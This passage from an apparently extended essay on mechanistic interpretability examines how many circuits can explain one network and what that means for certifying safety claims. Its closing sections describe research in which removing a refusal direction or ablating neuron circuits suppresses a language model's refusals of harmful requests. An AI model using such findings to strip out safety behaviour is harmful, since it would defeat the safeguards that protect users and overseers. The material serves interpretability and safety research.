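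*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that found partly redundant modules in the brains of mice. While a mouse waits to move, the activity of neurons on both sides of one brain region predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan for the movement, and the connection between them lets one side restore the other.

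Silencing only one side would not have shown this, because that side might have recovered on its own. The same is true of networks, so the test for genuine degeneracy described earlier disables two circuits separately and then together. When a network passes that test, an explanation that includes both mechanisms is better than one that includes only one, and it can be unique even though the network has more than one mechanism.

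Edelman and Gally also argued that natural selection requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it. That argument doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, because training adjusts one network's weights rather than selecting among a population of organisms.

### Philosophical proposals for neural networks

Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring mechanisms from observations. Researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should also check that the network uses the information they find, and distinguish what a component does from whether it matters. Research on zebra finches shows why the last distinction is important. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The brief silencing also disturbed other regions, which made the silenced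 one seem more important than it was.

The last principle is to look for what stays the same when conditions change. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. This principle resembles the fourth position above, but it involves comparing different networks or stages of training. Like the universality hypothesis, it therefore doesn't show that any one network has a unique explanation.

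Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a network implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, so that interventions on the two have matching results. They also connect the question of what an object computes to generalization and prediction, which helps explain what is wrong with Putnam's rock. The mapping between the rock's states and a computation was constructed from seven minutes of observations and can't be used to predict the eighth. A good account of a network should predict the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. Two accounts can both do this, so the requirement excludes trivial explanations without guaranteeing a unique one.

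Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) suggest comparing explanations by their virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different findings. They draw these from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including Bayesian reasoning and Thomas Kuhn's work. They single out compact proofs as promising. The verifier for permutation networks described earlier is an example, because it rewards an explanation for accuracy and for saving work.

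Virtues such as simplicity can rank explanations that pass the same tests, but it is less clear why the highest-ranked explanation should be true. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine regarded simplicity as a practical consideration that guides which beliefs people revise, and saw no sharp line between such considerations and evidence. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* defends a larger role for virtues and argues that they can help resolve actual cases in science. For neural networks, Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

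## Constraints that narrow the set of explanations

Besides a preference for simple explanations, researchers could add other conditions to the usual tests. These proposals concern the components an explanation leaves out, the interventions under which it must hold, the mapping from activations to variables, and the inputs it must cover. The four-neuron XOR network we worked through by hand earlier is convenient for trying them because we know all six of its sufficient circuits.

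### The sparsest circuit or the shortest description

Choosing the smallest circuit rules out any circuit that contains idle parts. In the XOR network, this leaves two of the six sufficient circuits, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. Whether we can choose between these two depends on what we count when we measure size.

| What we count | {h1, h2}: "OR and not AND" | {h3, h4}: "A and not B, or B and not A" |
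|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Non-zero weights and biases | 7 | 6 |
| AND, OR and NOT gates | 4 | 5 |

The first measure gives a tie, the second favours {h3, h4}, and the third favours {h1, h2}. One ReLU neuron can compute "A and not B", so it is reasonable to count it as a single gate. Both descriptions then have three gates and tie again. The shortest description therefore depends on the language used to write it, and the network's weights don't determine which language to use.

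Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simple or sparse explanations could not narrow the set to one in their networks. Choosing the smallest explanation can work in larger models, since He and colleagues found that the smallest set of heads for switching the answer was unique in each of their six models. But even a unique smallest explanation can be wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a sparse replacement for part of a model, such as a transcoder, may give the same results by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Preferring small circuits also hides redundancy, because the smallest circuit leaves out any second copy of a mechanism.

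### Components outside the circuit

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement from the theory of causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for the whole network, and researchers would need causal evidence that anything they left out doesn't matter.

How many explanations this constraint rules out depends on the ablation. In the XOR network, setting the omitted neurons to zero never changes the answer for any of the six circuits, because we used that test to find them. Giving the omitted neurons their values from another input is a harder test, and neither pair passes it, as the exchanges described earlier showed. The three triples also fail, so only the full set of four neurons remains.

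The requirement correctly rules out circuits that omit a parallel route, but here the only circuit left is the complete network, which simplifies nothing. It also rules out neither explanation of all four neurons, "OR and not AND" or two copies of XOR.

Almost every component of a language model has some small effect, so researchers also have to decide how small an effect to ignore. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments often differ. In three published circuits, including the one for IOI, the faithfulness scores depended heavily on such choices. A claim that the rest of the model doesn't matter is therefore specific to the ablation used to test it.

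### Filtering the circuits of one toy network

"Which Circuit Is It?", a series of blog posts from 2026, applies several of these tests in turn to a small network that learned XOR from slightly noisy inputs. The network has two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each. The researchers listed every subcircuit, so they couldn't miss one.

*How far can observation take us* compares only the circuits' outputs. Several sets of neurons were perfectly accurate on the four standard inputs. Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges didn't leave a single candidate, because some circuits had the same number of edges in different arrangements. The researchers then added noise to the inputs and tried values far from the standard ones, such as (0, 10), where the right answer is still 1. Two sets of neurons, numbered 34 and 44, performed best, but their results were too similar to choose between them.

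These rankings also depended on how the network was trained. In a second network, trained on data with almost no noise, circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47, but circuit 47 did better on distant inputs.

*Poking and editing the circuits* changes activations as well. Changing a neuron inside the circuit should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full network, and changing one outside it should have little effect on the network's answer.

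| Neuron changed | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Within its normal range | Circuit 34 predicted the full network slightly better than 44 |
| Inside the circuit | Far outside its normal range | Most circuits passed |
| Outside the circuit | Within its normal range | Circuits 34 and 44 both passed |
| Outside the circuit | Far outside its normal range | Every circuit failed |

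The extreme values helped least in narrowing the set of explanations. Inside the circuit, they probably pushed the tanh neurons into their flat region, where tanh(5) and tanh(50) are both almost exactly 1, so different circuits looked the same. Outside the circuit, they made every candidate fail.

Rushing and Nanda's warning about ablation also applies here. A network in a state it never reaches naturally is effectively a different system, so a circuit's failure there may reveal little about ordinary inputs. This is a good reason to discount the extreme values, but not to exclude every unnatural state. In the hand-worked XOR network, rejecting the reading "OR XOR AND" required a state that no input produces, although each neuron's value in that state occurs on some input. Interventions of this kind seem a reasonable default. Extreme values matter mainly to people who plan to make equally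 extreme edits.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats a whole circuit as one component and swaps activations between a clean run and a corrupted one. This gives four tests:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit's clean values restore the right answer in the corrupted run.
- **Necessity:** the circuit's corrupted values spoil the answer in the clean run.
- **Completeness:** clean values everywhere outside the circuit fail to restore the answer.
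- **Independence:** corrupted values everywhere outside the circuit fail to spoil it.

Several circuits scored perfectly on the first two tests. Only Circuit 34 had the highest score on the other two, which concern the neurons outside the circuit. The requirement that omitted components shouldn't matter therefore separated the candidates better than the tests of the circuit itself. But it favours larger circuits, since a circuit that includes every component omits nothing that could matter.

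Even then, the tests couldn't distinguish between the different sets of edges that can connect these neurons. Some of these sets were not nested, so choosing the smaller of two nested circuits would not identify a single circuit either. The results come from tiny networks trained on one task, so other networks may need different tests to distinguish between their circuits.

### Limits on the mapping

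Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the mapping between algorithm and network, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof rests on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that each possible output can be reached from some activations in every layer. The mapping can then identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After an intervention, it can select activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would therefore reflect the power of the mapping and be almost no evidence of how the network works.

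Experiments have compared three limits on how the variables in an explanation may be matched to a network's activations. The strictest requires each variable to have its own group of neurons. A looser one allows a linear change of axes before variables are assigned, as distributed alignment search does. The loosest allows a reversible neural network to transform the activations first.

One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With linear mappings, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of algorithms that first compare the items in a pair fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear mappings, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the variables were disappeared. The most complex mappings also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights.

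The IOI results were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear mappings gave it perfect IIA in untrained Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear mapping had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Linear mappings came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

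This is a practical reason to prefer linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference. A linear mapping will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. The mapping itself can also contribute to the result, since its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

Requiring simple mappings doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Both explanations of the complete XOR network satisfy the strictest limit, because each only divides the four neurons into two groups.

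### New inputs

An explanation that holds only for the examples used to find it may rely on memorizing them. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mappings succeeded on held-out IOI prompts, which would normally count as good evidence. But IIA was low when the held-out prompts contained only names absent from the mapping's training data. Another sample of the same kind may therefore not be enough, so the test inputs have to differ from the training data in a way that matters to the explanation.

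New inputs can separate explanations that fit the old ones equally well. But an explanation that works on one range of inputs may still fail on a wider one, as happened with the toy circuits. New inputs also can't separate explanations that agree on every possible input, such as the two accounts of the hand-worked XOR network.

### Training networks to have simpler circuits

The constraints so far apply to a finished network, but Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues for changing how networks are trained. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct outputs, so it leaves the internal features largely arbitrary. For example, two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. Training models to be smooth makes their gradients less arbitrary. Srinivas hopes that similar constraints could make features interpretable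 by design, but says which ones would work is still an open question.

The argument is convincing about different networks with the same behaviour. But, as with the universality hypothesis, training could make all networks alike and still leave each with several explanations. There is some evidence that training can reduce the number of explanations, since small networks had fewer when they had to learn several functions at once.

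Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a direct version of this approach in the 2025 paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

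They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing all nodes outside the circuit with their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same training loss. One circuit matches the closing quotation mark, single or double, to the one that opened the text. It has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, so it can be followed by hand.

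Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and the complete model did make that mistake. They could also cause an error by putting an extra open bracket in a comment before the list. Correct predictions about new inputs are much better evidence for an explanation than its small size.

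Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this limit as a challenge. One successor, which *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) credits to Drori, loses less capability by attaching a dense output layer to a sparse core.

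Another successor, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), limits activations instead of weights. It describes a small model trained on children's stories, in which each MLP block has 8,192 neurons and at most eight can be active on any token. These blocks are eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss. A language model's descriptions of individual neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy in the sparse model and 61% in the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing.

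The circuits in this model are small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its normal probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to meet the same standard, and the median circuit had 12.

### Easier to read or unique

Neither study shows that its circuits are unique. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. As with the copying circuits in Pythia, this result is evidence only against a second circuit that shares no nodes with the first. They used pruning to look for one small circuit per task, and in their main experiments they didn't count how many others were equally good.

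Some details suggest that redundancy survives sparse training. For the bracket task, Gao and colleagues merged a few nodes that seemed to do the same job and rescaled the result to compensate. After Korznikov and colleagues set the 11 neurons to zero in the model trained on children's stories, "eat" kept about 20% of its normal probability, so other neurons can produce part of the answer. The 2026 follow-up to Méloux and colleagues' enumeration also found only a weak correlation between sparse training and uniqueness, though in much smaller networks.

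Sparse models probably have fewer alternative circuits because they have far fewer connections. Gao and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test this by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges, as in the experiments on GPT-2 small. No one has run this test yet, so the evidence shows that sparse training makes circuits easier to read, but not whether it makes them unique.

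Each constraint depends on an assumption that researchers have to defend separately:

| Constraint | What it fixes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the smallest circuit or shortest description | Removes idle parts | The chosen measure of size is appropriate, and the network doesn't use redundant parts |
| Show that omitted components don't matter | Removes circuits that leave out a parallel route | The ablation method and the threshold for "doesn't matter" are appropriate |
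| Test new combinations of normal activations | Separates explanations that agree on all natural inputs | The network still works in its usual way in these states |
| Test extreme activations | Shows whether an explanation can guide extreme edits | Behaviour in these states is relevant to the question |
| Allow only simple mappings | Stops the mapping from doing the computation itself | The network stores its variables in an equally simple form |
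| Require success on new inputs | Removes explanations that memorized their examples | The new inputs differ in relevant ways but use the same mechanism |
| Train the network to be sparse | Makes circuits smaller and easier to read | The loss of capability is acceptable, and any lessons drawn for dense models carry over |

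## Reporting sets of explanations and certifying claims about them

Several explanations may remain after researchers apply every constraint they can defend. If they publish only one, readers can't tell how much of it depended on arbitrary choices. Researchers can instead describe the whole set, or make a narrower claim that holds whichever explanation is right.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to how often very different models predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose loss L is within a tolerance θ of the best model's:

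L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

If the best decision tree has an error rate of 10% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with an error rate of up to 11%. Researchers can then report how much a variable matters across the set instead of in one tree. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) lists algorithms that compute or estimate the set for decision trees, additive models and risk scores.

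A Rashomon set contains different models, not different explanations of one model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one arbitrary member of the set.

We can apply the idea to one network by replacing the models with circuits and the loss with the circuit's error. In the earlier XOR network, six of the 16 subsets of neurons pass at a cut-off of 0.25 and only one passes at 0.75. The Rashomon ratio, which is the set's share of all candidates, therefore falls from 37.5% to 6.25%. A count of explanations means little unless the researcher also states the candidates, the test and the tolerance. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines a similar set for explanations, but its members must be close to the true explanation, which nobody knows for a circuit.

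### Five circuits from one network

Researchers can't list every good circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search on resampled prompts. Suppose five searches return these circuits, made up of edges a to g:

| Edge | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Circuit 3 | Circuit 4 | Circuit 5 | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| b | yes | yes | yes | | | 60% |
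| c | yes | yes | yes | | | 60% |
| d | | | | yes | yes | 40% |
| e | | | | yes | yes | 40% |
| f | | yes | | | | 20% |
| g | | | | | yes | 20% |

The intersection, or common core, contains only edge a, which may not be able to do the task by itself. In the copying study described earlier, the edges common to all conditions were also less accurate than the full circuit. The union has all seven edges, including f and g, which could be noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that most runs select, here {a, b, c}. This is probably a working circuit, but it leaves out d and e, which may be a second route.

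Inclusion frequencies also don't show which edges occur together. The circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e}, {a, c, d} and {a, c, e} would give edges a to e the same frequencies as in the table, but they don't divide into two groups. The average overlap can also mislead. It is 43% for the circuits in the table, although every pair overlaps by either at least 75% or at most 20%. A report should therefore include the circuits themselves, or at least the overlap between each pair.

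*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their results are. Its experiments draw 100 datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeat the whole search on each. It separates variation caused by the sample of prompts from variation caused by the researcher's settings, since collecting more prompts can reduce only the first. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so researchers should run the search separately for each template. Otherwise, a single set of frequencies could combine mechanisms that handle different prompts.

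Statistics has a related method called stability selection, which keeps only the variables chosen in a large share of random subsamples. Its inventors, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, proved in 2010 that if each run selects q of p variables and the cut-off is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so for circuits of 200 edges, a 90% cut-off would give 40,000 / (0.8 × 32,500), or about 1.5 false edges. *A Bayes-Factor-Guided Approach to Post-Double Selection with Bootstrapped Multiple Imputation* (2026) notes that such guarantees depend on suitable assumptions. One is that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for edges in a network. The method can also hide degeneracy. If a network has two redundant routes and each run finds one at random, both fall below the cut-off.

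An inclusion frequency of 60% doesn't mean that the edge has a 60% chance of belonging to the mechanism. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found that bootstrap frequencies were biased even as estimates of how often the original method would select a variable. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) found that the resampling scheme affected how well the frequencies were calibrated in searches for causal graphs.

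A probability distribution over whole circuits would be more informative, but no published study seems to provide one for a language model. It would require a prior probability for each circuit and a way to calculate how likely the test results would be if that circuit were the mechanism. The share of runs that return a circuit can't be used as its probability, because that share partly depends on the search algorithm's biases. In the example, both routes could be real, and then the question of which one is the mechanism would have no right answer.

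### Thousands of settings for one search

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of the search as well as the prompts. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 gave a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about which layers dominate and how many components are involved. The flip rate F is the probability that two randomly chosen circuits give different statements:

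F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of circuits, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over the statements. If three of the five circuits above gave one statement and two gave another, F would be 1 − (6 + 2)/20 = 60%. Mahale's circuits had a flip rate of 73.2%, and only 41.1% of them gave the most common statement. Mahale proposes filing a statement only if the fraction of circuits that give it is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance. Even with a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the circuits would have to give the same statement.

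The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, partly because the circuits differed in size. They had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and about a third had only 10. A 10-edge circuit that lies inside a 1,000-edge one overlaps it by 1%. The two most common statements also describe circuits of different sizes, with early layers dominating the large circuits and late layers dominating the small ones. Mahale calls these statements contradictory, but a small circuit might contain only the last steps of a large one.

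A fairer comparison, using only circuits of equal size and only their dominant layers, gives a flip rate of 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The settings still matter a lot, but much less than the headline figure suggests. Mahale tested only one model and one task.

### Claims that state their equivalence class

Joshi and colleagues argue that each claim should name the quantity it is about (the estimand), the interventions it allows, and the class of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. A familiar claim is "These 26 attention heads are the circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small." Based on the results Wang and colleagues published, it could become:

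- Target quantity: the average difference between the logits of the right name and the repeated name on IOI prompts. It is 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit's value is within 0.46 of that.
- Permitted interventions: replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names.
- Equivalence class: every set of heads that comes at least as close under the same intervention. It includes a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that write against the right name. Nobody has counted the rest.

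The new version no longer implies that the 26 heads are necessary or that no other circuit would work. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how common such implications are. They judged that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The figure is uncertain because it depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

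The acceptable size of an equivalence class depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues note that classification with a linear probe tolerates any invertible linear change of the representation. Steering a model may only require finding the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual variables.

They also classify the claim that a component was necessary on a particular prompt as a counterfactual, which requires stronger evidence than an average effect. This seems less of an obstacle for neural networks than for most systems, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the component. Deciding what to hold fixed in the second run is harder. For example, ablating the name movers had a much larger effect when the researchers also froze the backup heads.

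### Comparing interpretations without finding them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They call a circuit an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation is a correct simplification of the circuit. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

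Their algorithm estimates this as follows:

1. Make altered copies of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the interpretation.
2. Take two versions of the first model and one of the second, and measure how well a linear map converts the internal representations of one version into those of another.
3. Score 1 if the two versions of the first model are at least as similar to each other as the first is to the second model, and 0 otherwise.
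4. Swap the roles of the models and score again. Repeat n times and add up all the scores to get s.
5. Calculate the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s/n and the congruity should both be near 1. If versions of the same model are more similar in 190 out of 200 comparisons, s/n is 1.9 and the congruity is 0.1. But the formula can also give a high score to models with different interpretations. If one model's versions are nearly identical and the other's vary widely, the first model could always score 1 and the second always 0, which gives a congruity of 1.

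Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand for six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

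Average congruity on IOI was 0.73 within one of the two model families (GPT-2 and Pythia), 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in a family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed.

Their theorems show that large differences in representation can rule out equivalence if the models' outputs are close and the representations meet certain conditions. Similar representations are weaker evidence of equivalence when an interpretation leaves out so much detail that very different circuits implement it. The method also can't determine which components are safe to change without a circuit, so it doesn't avoid the problems of circuit discovery.

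### The cost of certifying a claim

Most circuit studies estimate a success rate from a sample of prompts and compare it with a threshold. He et al. found that this procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate set, and 16% of the time with 2,000. They propose certificates, rules for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert a claim. With a certificate at level α, the probability of ever asserting a false claim is at most α, however long the experiment continues.

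Whether a certificate is possible depends on the information distance D\* between the real mechanism and the mechanisms that would make the claim false:

D\* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w_a × KL(P_a ‖ P′_a)

Here w_a is the share of trials spent on intervention a, P_a is the distribution of its results under the real mechanism, and P′_a is the distribution under a mechanism θ′ that falsifies the claim. D\* is the average information per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials as well as possible. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can reliably certify the claim. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs an average of at least log(1/α)/D\* interventions, which is about 300 for α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01.

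One of the recurrent networks described earlier is very close to this example. Its best set of at most three hidden units had a success rate of 94.0%, and the threshold was 90%. For a single success rate, the information distance is

0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) = 0.0102

This gives a minimum of 293 interventions, and the certificate from He and colleagues needed a median of 1,280. When the best set was only two percentage points above the threshold, the minimum rose to about 1,260, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions required.

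The theorem assumes finitely many interventions with finitely many possible results, that every result can occur under every mechanism, and that the probabilities change smoothly with the mechanism. A certificate also covers only the prompts, intervention and threshold that the researcher chose. The work is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and how much work they expected the audit to take. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to switch the model's answer, and the work required fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. They also certified claims about how models refuse harmful requests.

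### Why one witness is enough

One passing set of at most k parts, called a witness, is enough to certify the claim that some set of that size suffices. The researcher keeps an evidence score for each candidate set and asserts the claim when the average score across candidates reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If every candidate truly fails, the average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

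The recurrent network had 42 candidate sets. If evidence accumulates for only one of them and the rest score close to zero, that one's score must reach 42 × 20 = 840. Evidence multiplies from one trial to the next, so the number of trials needed depends on the logarithm of this target. The natural logarithm of 840 is 6.7 and that of 20 is 3.0, so testing 42 candidates instead of one only slightly more than doubles the number of trials needed.

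The certificate shows that some set of at most three units suffices, but not that the witness is the only such set. In this network, three sets passed the 90% threshold. To certify uniqueness, a researcher would have to rule out every other candidate.

Ruling out one candidate can take only a few interventions. If a pair of heads succeeded at least 90% of the time, two failures in a row would have a probability of at most 1%, so two failures are enough to reject it. One of the audited models had 336 heads and therefore 56,280 pairs, and He and colleagues ruled out all of them with 112,560 interventions. This helped certify that the smallest working set had exactly three heads, but not that only one set of three works. The model has about 6.3 million sets of three, so certifying uniqueness would take more than 12 million interventions even at two per set. Sets with success rates close to the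 threshold would take many more.

Certificates also can't choose between explanations that both pass every such test, like the two accounts of the full XOR network.

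## What multiplicity means for safety claims

Developers now cite evidence from inside a model when they argue that it is safe to release. If many explanations of the model pass the same tests, these arguments may become much weaker or barely change, depending on the logical form of the claim.

### Four kinds of claim

The toy network with two circuits, C1 and C2, gives its answer if either circuit produces it. Suppose the answer is harmful and a researcher has found C1 but not C2.

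| Claim | Is it true of this network? | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 can cause the behaviour | Yes | An intervention on C1 that reliably produces the behaviour |
| C1 is how the model does it | Only in part | Tests that could have favoured a rival explanation |
| Removing C1 removes the behaviour | No | Removal tests on varied inputs, and a search for other routes |
| The model has no mechanism for the behaviour | No | A search that would have found every route |

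The first claim needs only one example, so discovering C2 can't make it false. It is also a modest claim, because an intervention can produce a behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as the dispute over subspace patching showed.

The second claim gets weaker because someone who believes it will wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when C1 fails. In the toy network, a single ablation of C1 would reveal this mistake and show that the third claim is false. A real model may be harder to test, because the second route might work only on inputs that nobody tried. It might also be a backup that becomes active only after a particular ablation, as in self-repair.

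The fourth claim depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has five routes to a harmful behaviour, and a search finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A developer who disabled every route found and then declared the behaviour gone would be wrong 41% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding all five, the search would have to find each one with a probability of about 99%.

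Having several routes can also make a problem easier to notice. The same search would find at least one of the five 99.999% of the time, so researchers would rarely conclude that the original model had no such mechanism. That figure assumes that the search finds or misses each route independently. If all five routes respond only to a phrase the researchers never tried, the search could miss all of them.

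Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. A negative result is therefore informative only if the tests would have revealed the mechanism had it been there.

### How language models refuse

Much of the research on safety-relevant mechanisms concerns how models refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

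Later studies complicated this account. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently, and regions of activation space in which every direction influences refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that other researchers have traced safety behaviour to attention heads or small groups of neurons. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since heads and neurons can write to the same direction.

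*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides harmful requests, the sets included questions with missing information and tasks that the model cannot perform. Each set gave a different direction, and adding almost any of them made the models refuse much more often. Many different directions can therefore cause refusal. With a direction added, however, the models also refused most harmless requests, so this test can't show what normally determines which requests they refuse.

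Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing a direction estimated from one set often left other kinds of refusal in place, while removing one estimated from all 11 sets together had a much broader effect. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found some features shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind. The evidence therefore supports a common component better than either a single universal mechanism or 11 separate ones. Some of the differences are also complementary, because declining a dangerous request and asking for missing information are different behaviours.

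The opposite claim, that no single direction controls refusal, is harder to establish. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) makes this claim about GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The study estimated the direction in three ways, and none removed most refusals while leaving the text coherent. That is good evidence against those three candidates, but it doesn't rule out the infinitely many other directions in activation space.

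### Rival accounts of refusal

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests two rival accounts of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One group of features produces refusals in the language of content safety, and another produces more general deflections. The model might have two separate refusal circuits, or two detectors that feed one shared circuit. At layer 20, ablating each group mainly affected its own kind of refusal, which fits both accounts.

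The researchers therefore repeated the ablations at other layers. If the two detectors fed one shared circuit, the effects should merge in later layers. They stayed mostly separate through layer 31, but at that layer ablating the content-safety features also affected the other kind of refusal. The paper suggests that layer 31 controls the wording of refusals, but the shared-circuit account also predicts some merging. The estimate was also imprecise (0.65, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.35), so the test favours two circuits but is not conclusive.

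*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched three language models for circuits, here small sets of MLP neurons that could refuse without the other MLP neurons. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons. The circuits refused every harmful request in a test set, while the complete models refused only 16% to 48% of them. However, the search did not reward circuits for answering harmless requests, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored just as well.

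Independent searches of one Llama-3-8B checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. But two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.4%, so the circuits share far more than chance would produce. Removing a circuit from each of the three original models also reduced refusals on the test set to zero, whereas a fully redundant second circuit would have preserved some. The search method partly explains this result, because it favored circuits whose removal made the model comply. As with the sheaves found for IOI, a shared core with variable surroundings seems at least as likely as several complete mechanisms.

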